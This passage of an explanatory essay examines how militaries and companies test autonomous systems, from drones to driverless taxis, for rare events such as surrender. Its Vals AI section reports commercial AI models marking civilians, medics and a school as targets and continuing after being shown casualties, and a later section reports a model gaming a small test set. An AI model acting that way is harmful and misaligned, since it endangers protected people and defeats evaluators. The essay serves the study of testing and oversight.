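Almost all the tests of carry-over described so far took place in simulators or games. A drone that spares every surrendering person in a simulator may still attack one on a real battlefield, and no public study seems to compare military systems with and without rare-scenario training in real operations. Such a comparison would take a long time, because an army would need about 75 surrenders for each drone to tell one that misses 5% of surrenders from one that misses 20%. If one patrol in 10,000 contains a surrender, that means 750,000 patrols for each drone. The available evidence comes instead from laboratory robots, test flights, exercises and driverless taxis.

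Engineers call the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the simulator's errors from their effect on a policy's results, which they measure as

performance gap = |expected return in simulation − expected return in reality|.

No simulator is perfect, but a policy that tolerates the simulator's errors can still perform almost as well in the field. For rare events, the performance gap between simulation and the field is misleading because it compares averages. In the earlier patrol example, a drone that spared every surrendering soldier in the simulator but fired on every one in the field would have a gap of only about one per cent, and engineers might conclude that the training had carried over almost perfectly.

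### Which parts of the gap matter for rare events?

Most simulators treat a robot's frame as perfectly rigid and leave out the battery, whose voltage drops under load and changes with temperature and age. Many add noise of a fixed size to sensor readings, although real noise varies with motion, light and temperature. Simulated radio links are nearly free of the delays and lost messages that occur in real ones. Simulated people follow preset movements with a few basic reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit wrong assumptions about them. In war, it is also often impossible to model the enemy precisely, according to *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*, a programme description from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

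Omitting a small detail from a simulator can make a policy fail completely in the real world. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) cites an assembly task in which policies trained with a model of actuation timing succeeded in 50% of real attempts, while policies trained without it succeeded in none.

The differences between simulation and reality that matter most vary with the rare event. For recognising surrender, they are mainly in how the simulator reproduces camera images and human behaviour. The British Tornado shot down in 2003 had probably lost power to its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, and a simulator in which every friendly aircraft answers IFF signals would have left out that failure. For a new decoy, the difficulty is predicting what the enemy will invent.

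The most serious gaps between simulation and reality are probably in how people and enemies behave, because these are the hardest to correct. The usual remedy is to run the policy in the real world, compare the results with the simulator's, adjust the simulator and retrain. Every flight provides data about the battery, so engineers can soon model it better. But they may fly 10,000 patrols before they see one real surrender, and an enemy has good reason to hide a new tactic until it matters.

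Safety equipment can also widen the gap between simulation and real operations. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real robots often have protective mechanisms, such as virtual walls, that are missing from their simulators. A run-time guard could therefore stop a drone in a position it has never practised continuing from. If the guard halts the drone beside a trench just as a man raises his hands, the drone has to respond to the surrender from that unfamiliar position.

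### Randomising the simulator's settings

Engineers who don't know exactly what wind, weight or lighting to expect on a drone's real flights can vary them in every training episode. This is called domain randomisation, and it prevents the policy from relying on one particular value. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that the aim is for the real world to fall within the range covered in training.

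The method can work very well. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes an unmanned boat that collects floating waste. Its policy was trained in a simulator and used on the water without further training, and the boat finished its runs an average of about 4 centimetres from the target. With physical payloads on board, it used much more energy than the simulator had predicted, because the simulator did not model the extra drag or the shift in the centre of mass. The boat missed a target on the first pass only when its right thruster had lost much of its power. The researchers consider that fault beyond the boat's practical limits. If they are right, more training would not have helped.

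Randomisation covers errors in quantities that the simulator already contains. *World Models* (2026) points out that it varies settings inside a fixed physics engine, whose basic assumptions may themselves be wrong. For example, a simple simulator might calculate a drone's forward acceleration as

acceleration = (*T* − *cv*²) ÷ *m*,

where *T* is the thrust, *c* the drag, *v* the speed and *m* the mass. If engineers draw *T*, *c* and *m* at random for each flight, they cover mistakes in all three. Now suppose that the real motors weaken as the battery heats up. Thrust in the simulator stays constant throughout a flight, so no choice of the three numbers makes the drone lose power halfway. It will have practised with weak motors, but never with motors that were weakening.

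*Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) gives the example of a two-legged robot. A simulator that records only the robot's position and speed can't distinguish a robot standing firmly from one about to fall after a sharp turn, although the two need to do different things next. Similarly, a simulator that records only where a soldier is and whether he has a rifle would treat a man who surrenders with his rifle slung on his back as a fighter. Trying more positions and lighting conditions wouldn't help until the simulator also included his hands, his movements and his decision to give up.

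### Learned dogfighting on the X-62A

The best public evidence that a learned combat policy can work outside a simulator comes from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE). In August 2020, the programme held a contest between AI pilots flying simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, policies from four teams flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names the teams as EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that built the RAPT search tool.

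On those first flights, the opponents and the weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which DARPA's account doesn't identify. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said that checking the difference between simulator and flight was a critical purpose of such tests, and that the team could update a policy and fly it again within hours.

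The team had made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI every day and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. In all, they changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The published accounts don't separate corrections for simulator errors from other improvements, so the number of changed lines doesn't measure the gap between simulation and real flight.

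The last step was a dogfight against a human-piloted F-16. The X-62A began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during these dogfights.

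The 21 flights are strong evidence that a policy trained largely in simulation can control a fighter in close combat once engineers have corrected it with flight data. None of the accounts mentions a rare event, such as an airliner entering the area or a friendly aircraft whose IFF transponder has failed. Nightly retraining also suits problems that come up every day. An event that occurs on one flight in 10,000 has about a 0.2% chance of occurring in 21 flights, so the engineers would almost certainly have had no data on it for retraining.

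Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Kohler that every lesson from the programme applies to any task for an autonomous system. That may be true of lessons about testing software safely in the air, but a policy's skill in turning behind an opponent does not help it decide whether the other aircraft is an enemy. DARPA's *ACE* mentions further combat demonstrations in 2024 but no rare-event tests.

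### Many crude simulations or one detailed one?

Alvaro Velasquez, who manages another DARPA programme called TIAMAT, argues in DARPA's *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023) that a policy trained in one detailed simulator overfits to that simulator's physics. The programme is based on the hypothesis that a policy will adapt better if it is trained instead in many crude simulators that look and behave differently but share the same underlying concepts.

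Another reason is that training in detailed simulation takes far too long for the Air Force's 24-hour planning cycle, as *From Abstraction to Reality* notes (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025). TIAMAT aims to move a policy to a new place or machine within a day.

The shared concepts are called semantic anchors. Doors, for example, come in many designs, but all give access to something. *Teaching machines to learn like humans*, from the research institute SRI, one of the participants, uses the example of a chair. A program that has memorised pictures of four-legged chairs may fail to recognise a recliner, while one that has learned what chairs are for could recognise even a stack of rocks as one. Surrender seems well suited to this approach, because a man waving a shirt and a tank crew standing on their vehicle are both showing that they have stopped fighting. The danger is that similar-looking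 actions can mean opposite things, since a man raising an arm may be surrendering or about to throw a grenade.

TIAMAT has two 18-month phases, each with a competition. In the first phase, the teams work entirely in simulation. They get an hour to prepare for an indoor and an outdoor setting that are new to their programs, and then receive a new task. In the second phase, they get eight hours of practice with a four-legged robot at an undisclosed location. A separate contest involves autonomous racing cars. The likely measures for the first phase include how long a program takes to adapt and whether it finds the right objects, but not how it handles a rare, dangerous event. No results seem to have been published.

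Smaller experiments give the idea some support. *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (2025) found that a crude simulator needed some realism, but that removing certain realistic details made the physical robots perform better. In one task, giving the simulated robots a realistic size reduced the score from 0.90 to 0.20. The researchers explain that complexity can make a task harder to learn without helping the result carry over to real robots.

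Deng and colleagues got a crude simulator to work by correcting it with data from a real robot. They recorded what the robot did after each action, set the simulator to the same state, applied the same action and trained a network to predict the real outcome. The network also took the robot's earlier movements as input, since a recent sharp turn suggests that the robot may be unsteady. They report success on a small humanoid robot and in simulated tests where other methods, including a strong version of randomisation, failed. But this correction needs real examples, which are missing for surrender.

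BAE Systems' *What they never told you about autonomy* (2026) takes the opposite position. BAE's technology director, Robert Merryweather, claims that the value of simulated experience "depends entirely on the quality of the synthetic world". He warns that a route that looks safe in a simplified simulator may be very dangerous in reality, and that tactics that beat a simplistic enemy may fail against a capable one. BAE has a commercial interest in this view because it sells detailed simulators, and the article offers no measurements to support it.

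Both sides may be right about different details. The researchers who built the waste-collecting boat recommend modelling its thrusters accurately first and the water second, and found that more realistic errors in detecting the target added little. For surrender, the simulator needs realistic hands, faces and hesitation, but a rough model of mud is probably enough. A crude simulator that shows soldiers as dots would leave out surrender, as would a very expensive one whose soldiers aren't programmed to do it.

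### Trouble at sea and in the desert

The US Navy's 2025 trials of drone boats show that systems can fail before they meet an enemy. David Jeans of Reuters reported that one boat stalled during a test off California in July. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water. Weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a different drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but he was rescued.

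A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The Navy and the two boat builders declined to comment, so this explanation rests on one anonymous source. The report doesn't describe how the software was trained, so the accidents are not evidence for or against rare-scenario training. They do suggest that a simulator should include the connections between suppliers' systems as well as the boats and the sea.

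The US Army had different problems during an exercise at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert, scheduled for 20 to 29 July (U.S. Army, *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, 2026). DefenseScoop interviewed soldiers who were fighting a simulated war against another Army unit there (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026). Some drones overheated in temperatures above 100 °F (38 °C). Ridges cut radio links, wind limited how far the drones could fly, and jamming disturbed the video until operators flew the drones higher.

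The Wall Street Journal also reported on the exercise. According to Sky News Arabia's summary, one drone needed a long time to charge and another ten minutes to get into the air, while Ukrainian soldiers can launch drones of that size in under a minute. Minval, an Azerbaijani outlet citing the same report, adds that soldiers used no more than half of the drones' maximum flight time, to save the batteries and avoid losing aircraft.

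The drones themselves caused only part of the trouble. The units had to share the airspace, which kept many flights short, and the manufacturer Teledyne complained that its operators had very little training. One water-cooled drone worked day and night. The scouts flying another model had no crashes after they began using an antenna on a tripod to extend its range.

These failures are poor evidence about learned policies, because the soldiers identified targets themselves from the video and the drones did little on their own beyond following a target or flying home after losing the link. The failures also reveal little about rare events, since heat is normal in a desert in July.

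Ordinary conditions can prevent a correct response to a rare event. In the surrender scenario described earlier, the drone keeps the man in view and waits for its operator. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett told DefenseScoop that his drone, Anduril's Bolt-M, overheated if it stayed in the air too long, so he had to keep it moving instead of letting it hover. A drone with that weakness might recognise a surrender correctly but have to leave or land before anyone could take the man prisoner. This failure would not appear in a simulator that doesn't model heat.

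### Driverless taxis in a power cut

Civilian driving offers far more experience than any military programme. Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, claims over 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. At the average American rate given earlier, human drivers would have had about 194 police-reported crashes over that distance. That is enough to compare rates of ordinary crashes, if the comparison accounts for the kinds of road. But American roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the same distance can't establish much about deaths. A crash rate also combines the effects of sensors, maps, rules and training, so we can't tell from it how much practice on rare scenarios contributed.

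Training in simulation can miss a serious failure. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo's cars had stopped mid-ride around the city, and described videos of several standing in the road with their hazard lights flashing. A stationary car is unlikely to cause a serious crash, but it can delay an ambulance.

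Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally requests confirmation that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. This is the company's own account, which Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) relays without an independent investigation.

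This can happen quickly. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and its staff can answer ten requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every five hours, which makes about three requests a minute. In a power cut, each moving car asks once every 20 minutes, which makes 50 requests a minute at first. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the backlog stops growing once 800 cars are stuck and 200 are moving. Each stuck car then waits about 80 minutes for help.

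Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Afterwards, it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions without working traffic lights more decisively. That should help in the next power cut, but a flood or an earthquake could cause the same backlog for a different reason.

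A military fleet could have the same problem, since the patrol drone also alerts its operator when it sees a possible surrender. If a hundred drones sent alerts within a few minutes, because a whole company was giving up or because smoke had caused false detections, the operators would fall behind. An enemy who noticed this could cause it deliberately by having a few men in every trench raise their hands at once. Training episodes with only one drone can't reveal this weakness, because its alerts never have to wait behind those of other drones. Engineers would have to simulate the whole fleet together with the operators who respond to it.

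## How can anyone show that a system will handle rare events?

Suppose a company claims that its patrol drone wrongly attacks someone on fewer than one patrol in 10,000. The army's simplest check is to run representative trials and count the failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. So if *n* trials produce no failure, the army can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

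3 ÷ *n*.

To show that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the army needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the army needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failure. Strictly, any change to the software restarts the count, because the new version may fail where the old one didn't. Even if all 21 test flights of the AI-flown X-62A had used the same software and gone perfectly, they would only have shown a failure rate below about 14%.

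Staging the rare event saves a lot of flying. If a drone meets 60 staged surrenders and attacks nobody, its failure rate per surrender is below 5%. If one patrol in 10,000 contains a surrender, the drone would wrongly attack a surrendering man in fewer than one patrol in 200,000. Showing this by ordinary flying would take 600,000 patrols without a wrongful attack. The calculation assumes that the estimate of how often soldiers surrender is right and that the staged surrenders resemble real ones. It also covers only surrender, so the army would need another 60 trials for wounded men lying still and 60 more for medics.

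### When is a trial representative?

The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and have the same mix of conditions as the field. Simulated trials can easily fail to be independent. If engineers make 30,000 episodes by varying the light and wind in 300 scenes, and the drone's failures depend mostly on the scene, they have closer to 300 independent trials. If the drone never fails, the test then shows a failure rate below 1 in 100, not below 1 in 10,000.

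Trials cannot reliably match an enemy's mix of tactics, because the enemy can change it. Suppose that one decoy design fools the drone and turns up in one encounter in 100,000. A test of 30,000 encounters has a 74% chance of missing it. If the enemy then notices that the decoy works and uses it in every tenth encounter, the drone's failure rate rises ten-thousandfold, even though the drone has not changed. The retrained Go program described earlier had the same problem when it faced a new attacker.

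An army can still use the rule if it states the claim narrowly, for example "below 1 in 10,000 against the tactics seen up to March". The claim needs an expiry date, and the army should repeat the tests whenever the enemy changes its methods.

### What does a failure search add?

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) shows how easily a clean test record can mislead. It describes policies trained to drive a simulated car around randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall, and to keep a simulated, jointed human figure on its feet from random starting postures. After about 300,000 training episodes, the typical human figure fell once in 110,000 episodes. An engineer who tested it for 10,000 episodes would have had a 91% chance of seeing no falls.

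Failures were too rare for a search to learn from, so the researchers used the policy's own past. Early in training it had failed far more often, and they assumed that it had failed in related ways. Their search worked in three steps:

1. During training, record every starting condition, the stage that training had reached, and whether the policy failed.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from a starting condition.
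3. Draw many ordinary starting conditions, run the finished policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until it fails.

The search needed 5 episodes to find a crash for the typical car, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the typical figure, it needed 33 instead of 110,000, which cut the expected time from 77 hours to about 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor.

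The researchers also used importance weights to turn the failures they found into failure rates. They needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the figure's true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. They then compared 50 versions of the figure's policy saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the search-based estimates was over three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing.

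These were simple tasks, and the search changed only how each episode began. The search also depends on failures early in training resembling those that remain later. Suppose an untrained drone shoots at anyone who moves, while the finished drone fails only when a white cloth looks like a muzzle flash. A search based on the early records would then test the wrong episodes. Uesato and colleagues add that if the predictor underestimates the risk of failure from some starting conditions, a limited sample will often make the failure rate look too low.

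A search that finds even one failure disproves the claim that a system never fails, but finding none proves much less, because a fault may involve something the simulator doesn't model or conditions the search didn't cover. Engineers could test the search by planting faults in a copy of the drone's software, such as ignoring white cloth at dusk, and counting how many it finds. If it found 19 out of 20, they would have reason to trust it for similar faults, but not for kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

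### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Counting failures throws away the near misses. A method published by Jones and colleagues in 2025 uses them, by giving every test scenario a risk score and measuring how quickly the highest scores thin out. If *S*(*τ*) is the share of scenarios that score above *τ*, the method assumes that for high scores

log *S*(*τ*) ≈ *aτ* + *b*.

It fits *a* and *b* to the worst few scores in the test, then extends the line to the score that only one scenario in *n* should exceed:

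*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*.

In an invented example, a drone's score rises as it comes closer to firing on a protected person, and it fires at 9. In the tests, one scenario in 10 scores above 2, one in 100 above 4 and one in 1,000 above 6, so scores become ten times rarer with every 2 points. If this pattern continues, the drone would fire in about one scenario in 32,000, even though it never came close to firing in the tests.

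*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes when such forecasts go wrong. They usually err on the safe side, predicting worse failures than occur. But they can dangerously underestimate failures when a rare kind of scenario is missing from the test set and present in use. For example, if every test was an ordinary patrol, the forecast line describes only how ordinary patrols go wrong, and a surrender may score far above it.

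Their remedy, published in May 2026, is to retrain the system until the forecast is accurate. They repeatedly split a pool of scenarios into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, used the small set to forecast the worst scores in the large one, and adjusted the system to reduce the forecast error. At first, training often made the system predictable by making it worse, so they blocked every adjustment that would raise a scenario's risk score.

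They tested this on a policy that had to cross an 8-by-8 grid without stepping on traps. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% were full of them. A test set of about 100 layouts rarely included one of these, but the deployment set of about 2,000 usually contained around three. The table shows how much each approach reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst layout. Recalibration here means correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the policy.

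| Approach | Error reduced by a factor of | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Policy unchanged | – | 6 |
| Training to lower the risk directly | 15 | 26 |
| Training for predictable failures | 14 | 52 |

Training for predictability also cut the policy's worst shortfall by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for training on the risk directly. In another experiment, where a small language model had to keep a password secret, training for predictability reduced the forecast error about 60-fold, while the alternatives reduced it less than 20-fold.

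Schwarzer and Niekum describe both experiments as proofs of concept, with artificial rare cases and risk scores that they could calculate exactly, which nobody can do for a drone in a smoky trench. Their training pools also contained the rare kind of scenario, so somebody had to know about it beforehand. The method might help an army forecast how badly a drone will handle unusual surrenders, but it gives no warning of a kind of event that nobody put in the pool.

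### Scenarios the developers have not seen

A system can pass a test by learning the specific cases in it. When Schwarzer and Niekum kept the same split between a small and a large set of inputs throughout training, the model adjusted its scores on the small set but not the large one, and the forecast improved only for the inputs in the small set. To prevent this, they had to draw a new split at every step.

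Uesato and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested each of five figures on the starting postures that had made it fall during training. One figure would have passed a test made up of its old failures, because all those postures had become safe, but it still fell from others.

Holding some scenarios out of training helps to prevent this, but if the same people write both sets, both will tend to omit the same situations. A developer who never thought of a wounded man lying still will leave him out of both the training and the test. An independent team writing the test is less likely to make the same omission. The team should know the drone's mission and the rules for opening fire but not the training scenarios, and it should use its own performers, places and, if possible, simulator.

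The team also has to limit what it tells the developers about the results. If it returns the clips that the drone failed, the developers will train on them and the clips will no longer be held out. Even if the team reports only a pass or fail, the test becomes less reliable with repeated attempts. Suppose a drone misses 5% of surrenders, and the test is 60 held-out surrenders with no failures allowed. The drone has a 4.6% chance of passing. If the company submits 20 equally poor versions whose results are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one passes, and the company can sell that one. The army should limit the number of attempts or write new scenarios for each.

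Independent testers also need to know what the right response is. Experienced soldiers can usually agree on whether a drone should have spared a man, but an AI commander's plans are much harder to judge. In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) expect people to have trouble trusting reinforcement learning systems that command whole operations when the process is too large for a human to evaluate. They also warn that broader tasks need more data, and that the Pentagon may not be able to supply enough. They found published fixes for individual problems, but none for all the problems that a broad military application would probably have. They recommend starting with narrow systems on smaller problems. This would also leave testers with fewer kinds of rare event to cover.

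### An outside test of commercial models

In November 2026, Vals AI, a company outside the armed forces, tested how AI models treat people and objects that the law protects. The company's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. The models had to mark military targets in almost 200 views of the scene, which imitated those from kamikaze, bomber and observer drones. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that 14 AI systems were tested.

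The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated as targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that in images released with the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and, in a single scene, about 14 civilians. An Albanian report, Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, adds that models failed to recognise journalists in visible press vests as protected.

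The most quoted percentages measure how willing the models were to do the task, not how often they made mistakes. Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to plain requests, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79%. These figures count any target, including a tank that an army could lawfully attack.

Another part of the study gives a result closer to an error rate. Vals gave the models real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military complex. An American strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed over 150 civilians, most of them children. NDTV reports that Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of responses and that OpenAI's three models never did. The models clearly differed, but this test covered only one place.

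In a third test, models reported whether people were visible in drone images. Simulated strikes followed the positive reports, and the models were then shown the casualties. Most continued the task. GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, although images of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports. Testers who stop an episode at the first mistake would miss this kind of behaviour.

Vals AI states that it did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real American military work, and did not establish how well the models would work in a weapon. Most of the drone scenes were generated images. An Anthropic spokesperson said in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* that the study assessed image recognition, not competence in any real operation, and that such uses break the company's rules. The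 models were general-purpose commercial products, not the recognisers that drones carry. The test's 200 views were also too few to measure a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000. If 20 of them had shown a surrender and a model had marked none of those 20, the result would only have shown that its failure rate was below 15%.

The errors Vals found were common enough for a small test to reveal without a failure search. The same was true of the errors in an older study, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), in which three models, now outdated, took part in 90 simulated crises. All three chose to strike civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

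For drones, the results may matter most during training. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that Vals considers general-purpose models hard to use for real-time targeting, because they respond slowly and drones have little computing power on board. Vals sees a more immediate risk in using them to label combat videos in bulk as training data for autonomous targeting. A model that labels surrendering men as targets would pass that mistake on to every drone trained on the clips. If the army also used that model to label the test clips, drones that repeated the mistake would score well.

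The risk extends to weapons that a person fires. *Testing the Limits* (Dorsey, 2026) argues that the limits AI companies promote, such as refusing to power fully autonomous weapons, divert attention from tools that already help people select and validate targets. Such a tool could mislabel a school on a planner's screen.

### Official rules and the people who check them

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons, and the British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 covers dependable AI. Any such policy would have to name the rare events that a test must include. Requiring realistic trials wouldn't be enough, since thousands of realistic patrols may pass without a surrender. The policy would also have to let testers study the system and change their tactics between trials, as an adaptive enemy would, and require that the testers don't answer to the people buying the weapon.

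In the United States, that independence comes from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to its staff, writing in a memo that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The memo reduced the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, a cut of about three-quarters. But only 94 people, including military staff, were working there, and the memo left room for 46, a cut of about half.

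The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the effects of the cuts to the testing office in a report of 30 June 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises the main findings. The testing office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, after years in which the number stayed between 237 and 266. Some of the programmes that left its oversight had finished testing, and others had merged or ended. By February 2026, it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast track for new weapons. Staff told the auditors that they each had more programmes, often outside their own field, and that the office was short of expertise in electronic warfare. It had grown back to 45 posts by September 2025.

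The GAO warned that weapons may reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it reported no confirmed case. Its figures cover all weapons, so they don't show how many autonomous systems lost their independent testers. Still, tests of rare events are the ones a stretched office is most likely to drop, because each takes special preparation and usually reveals no failure.

Outsiders can also see less of the results. On 30 July 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, and readers now need a military identity card to see them (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publication helps get dangerous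 faults fixed. The law requires the office to put the reports online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

The Pentagon's reason is partly sound for learned systems, because a published list of the conditions in which a drone fails would spare an enemy from having to find them. But the office could keep those conditions secret and still publish the kinds of event it tested, the number of trials and the number of failures. If it reported 60 staged surrenders and no wrongful attacks, readers could work out that the tests support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%, but no stronger claim. They could also ask why a kind of event, such as an encounter with wounded soldiers, had not been tested.
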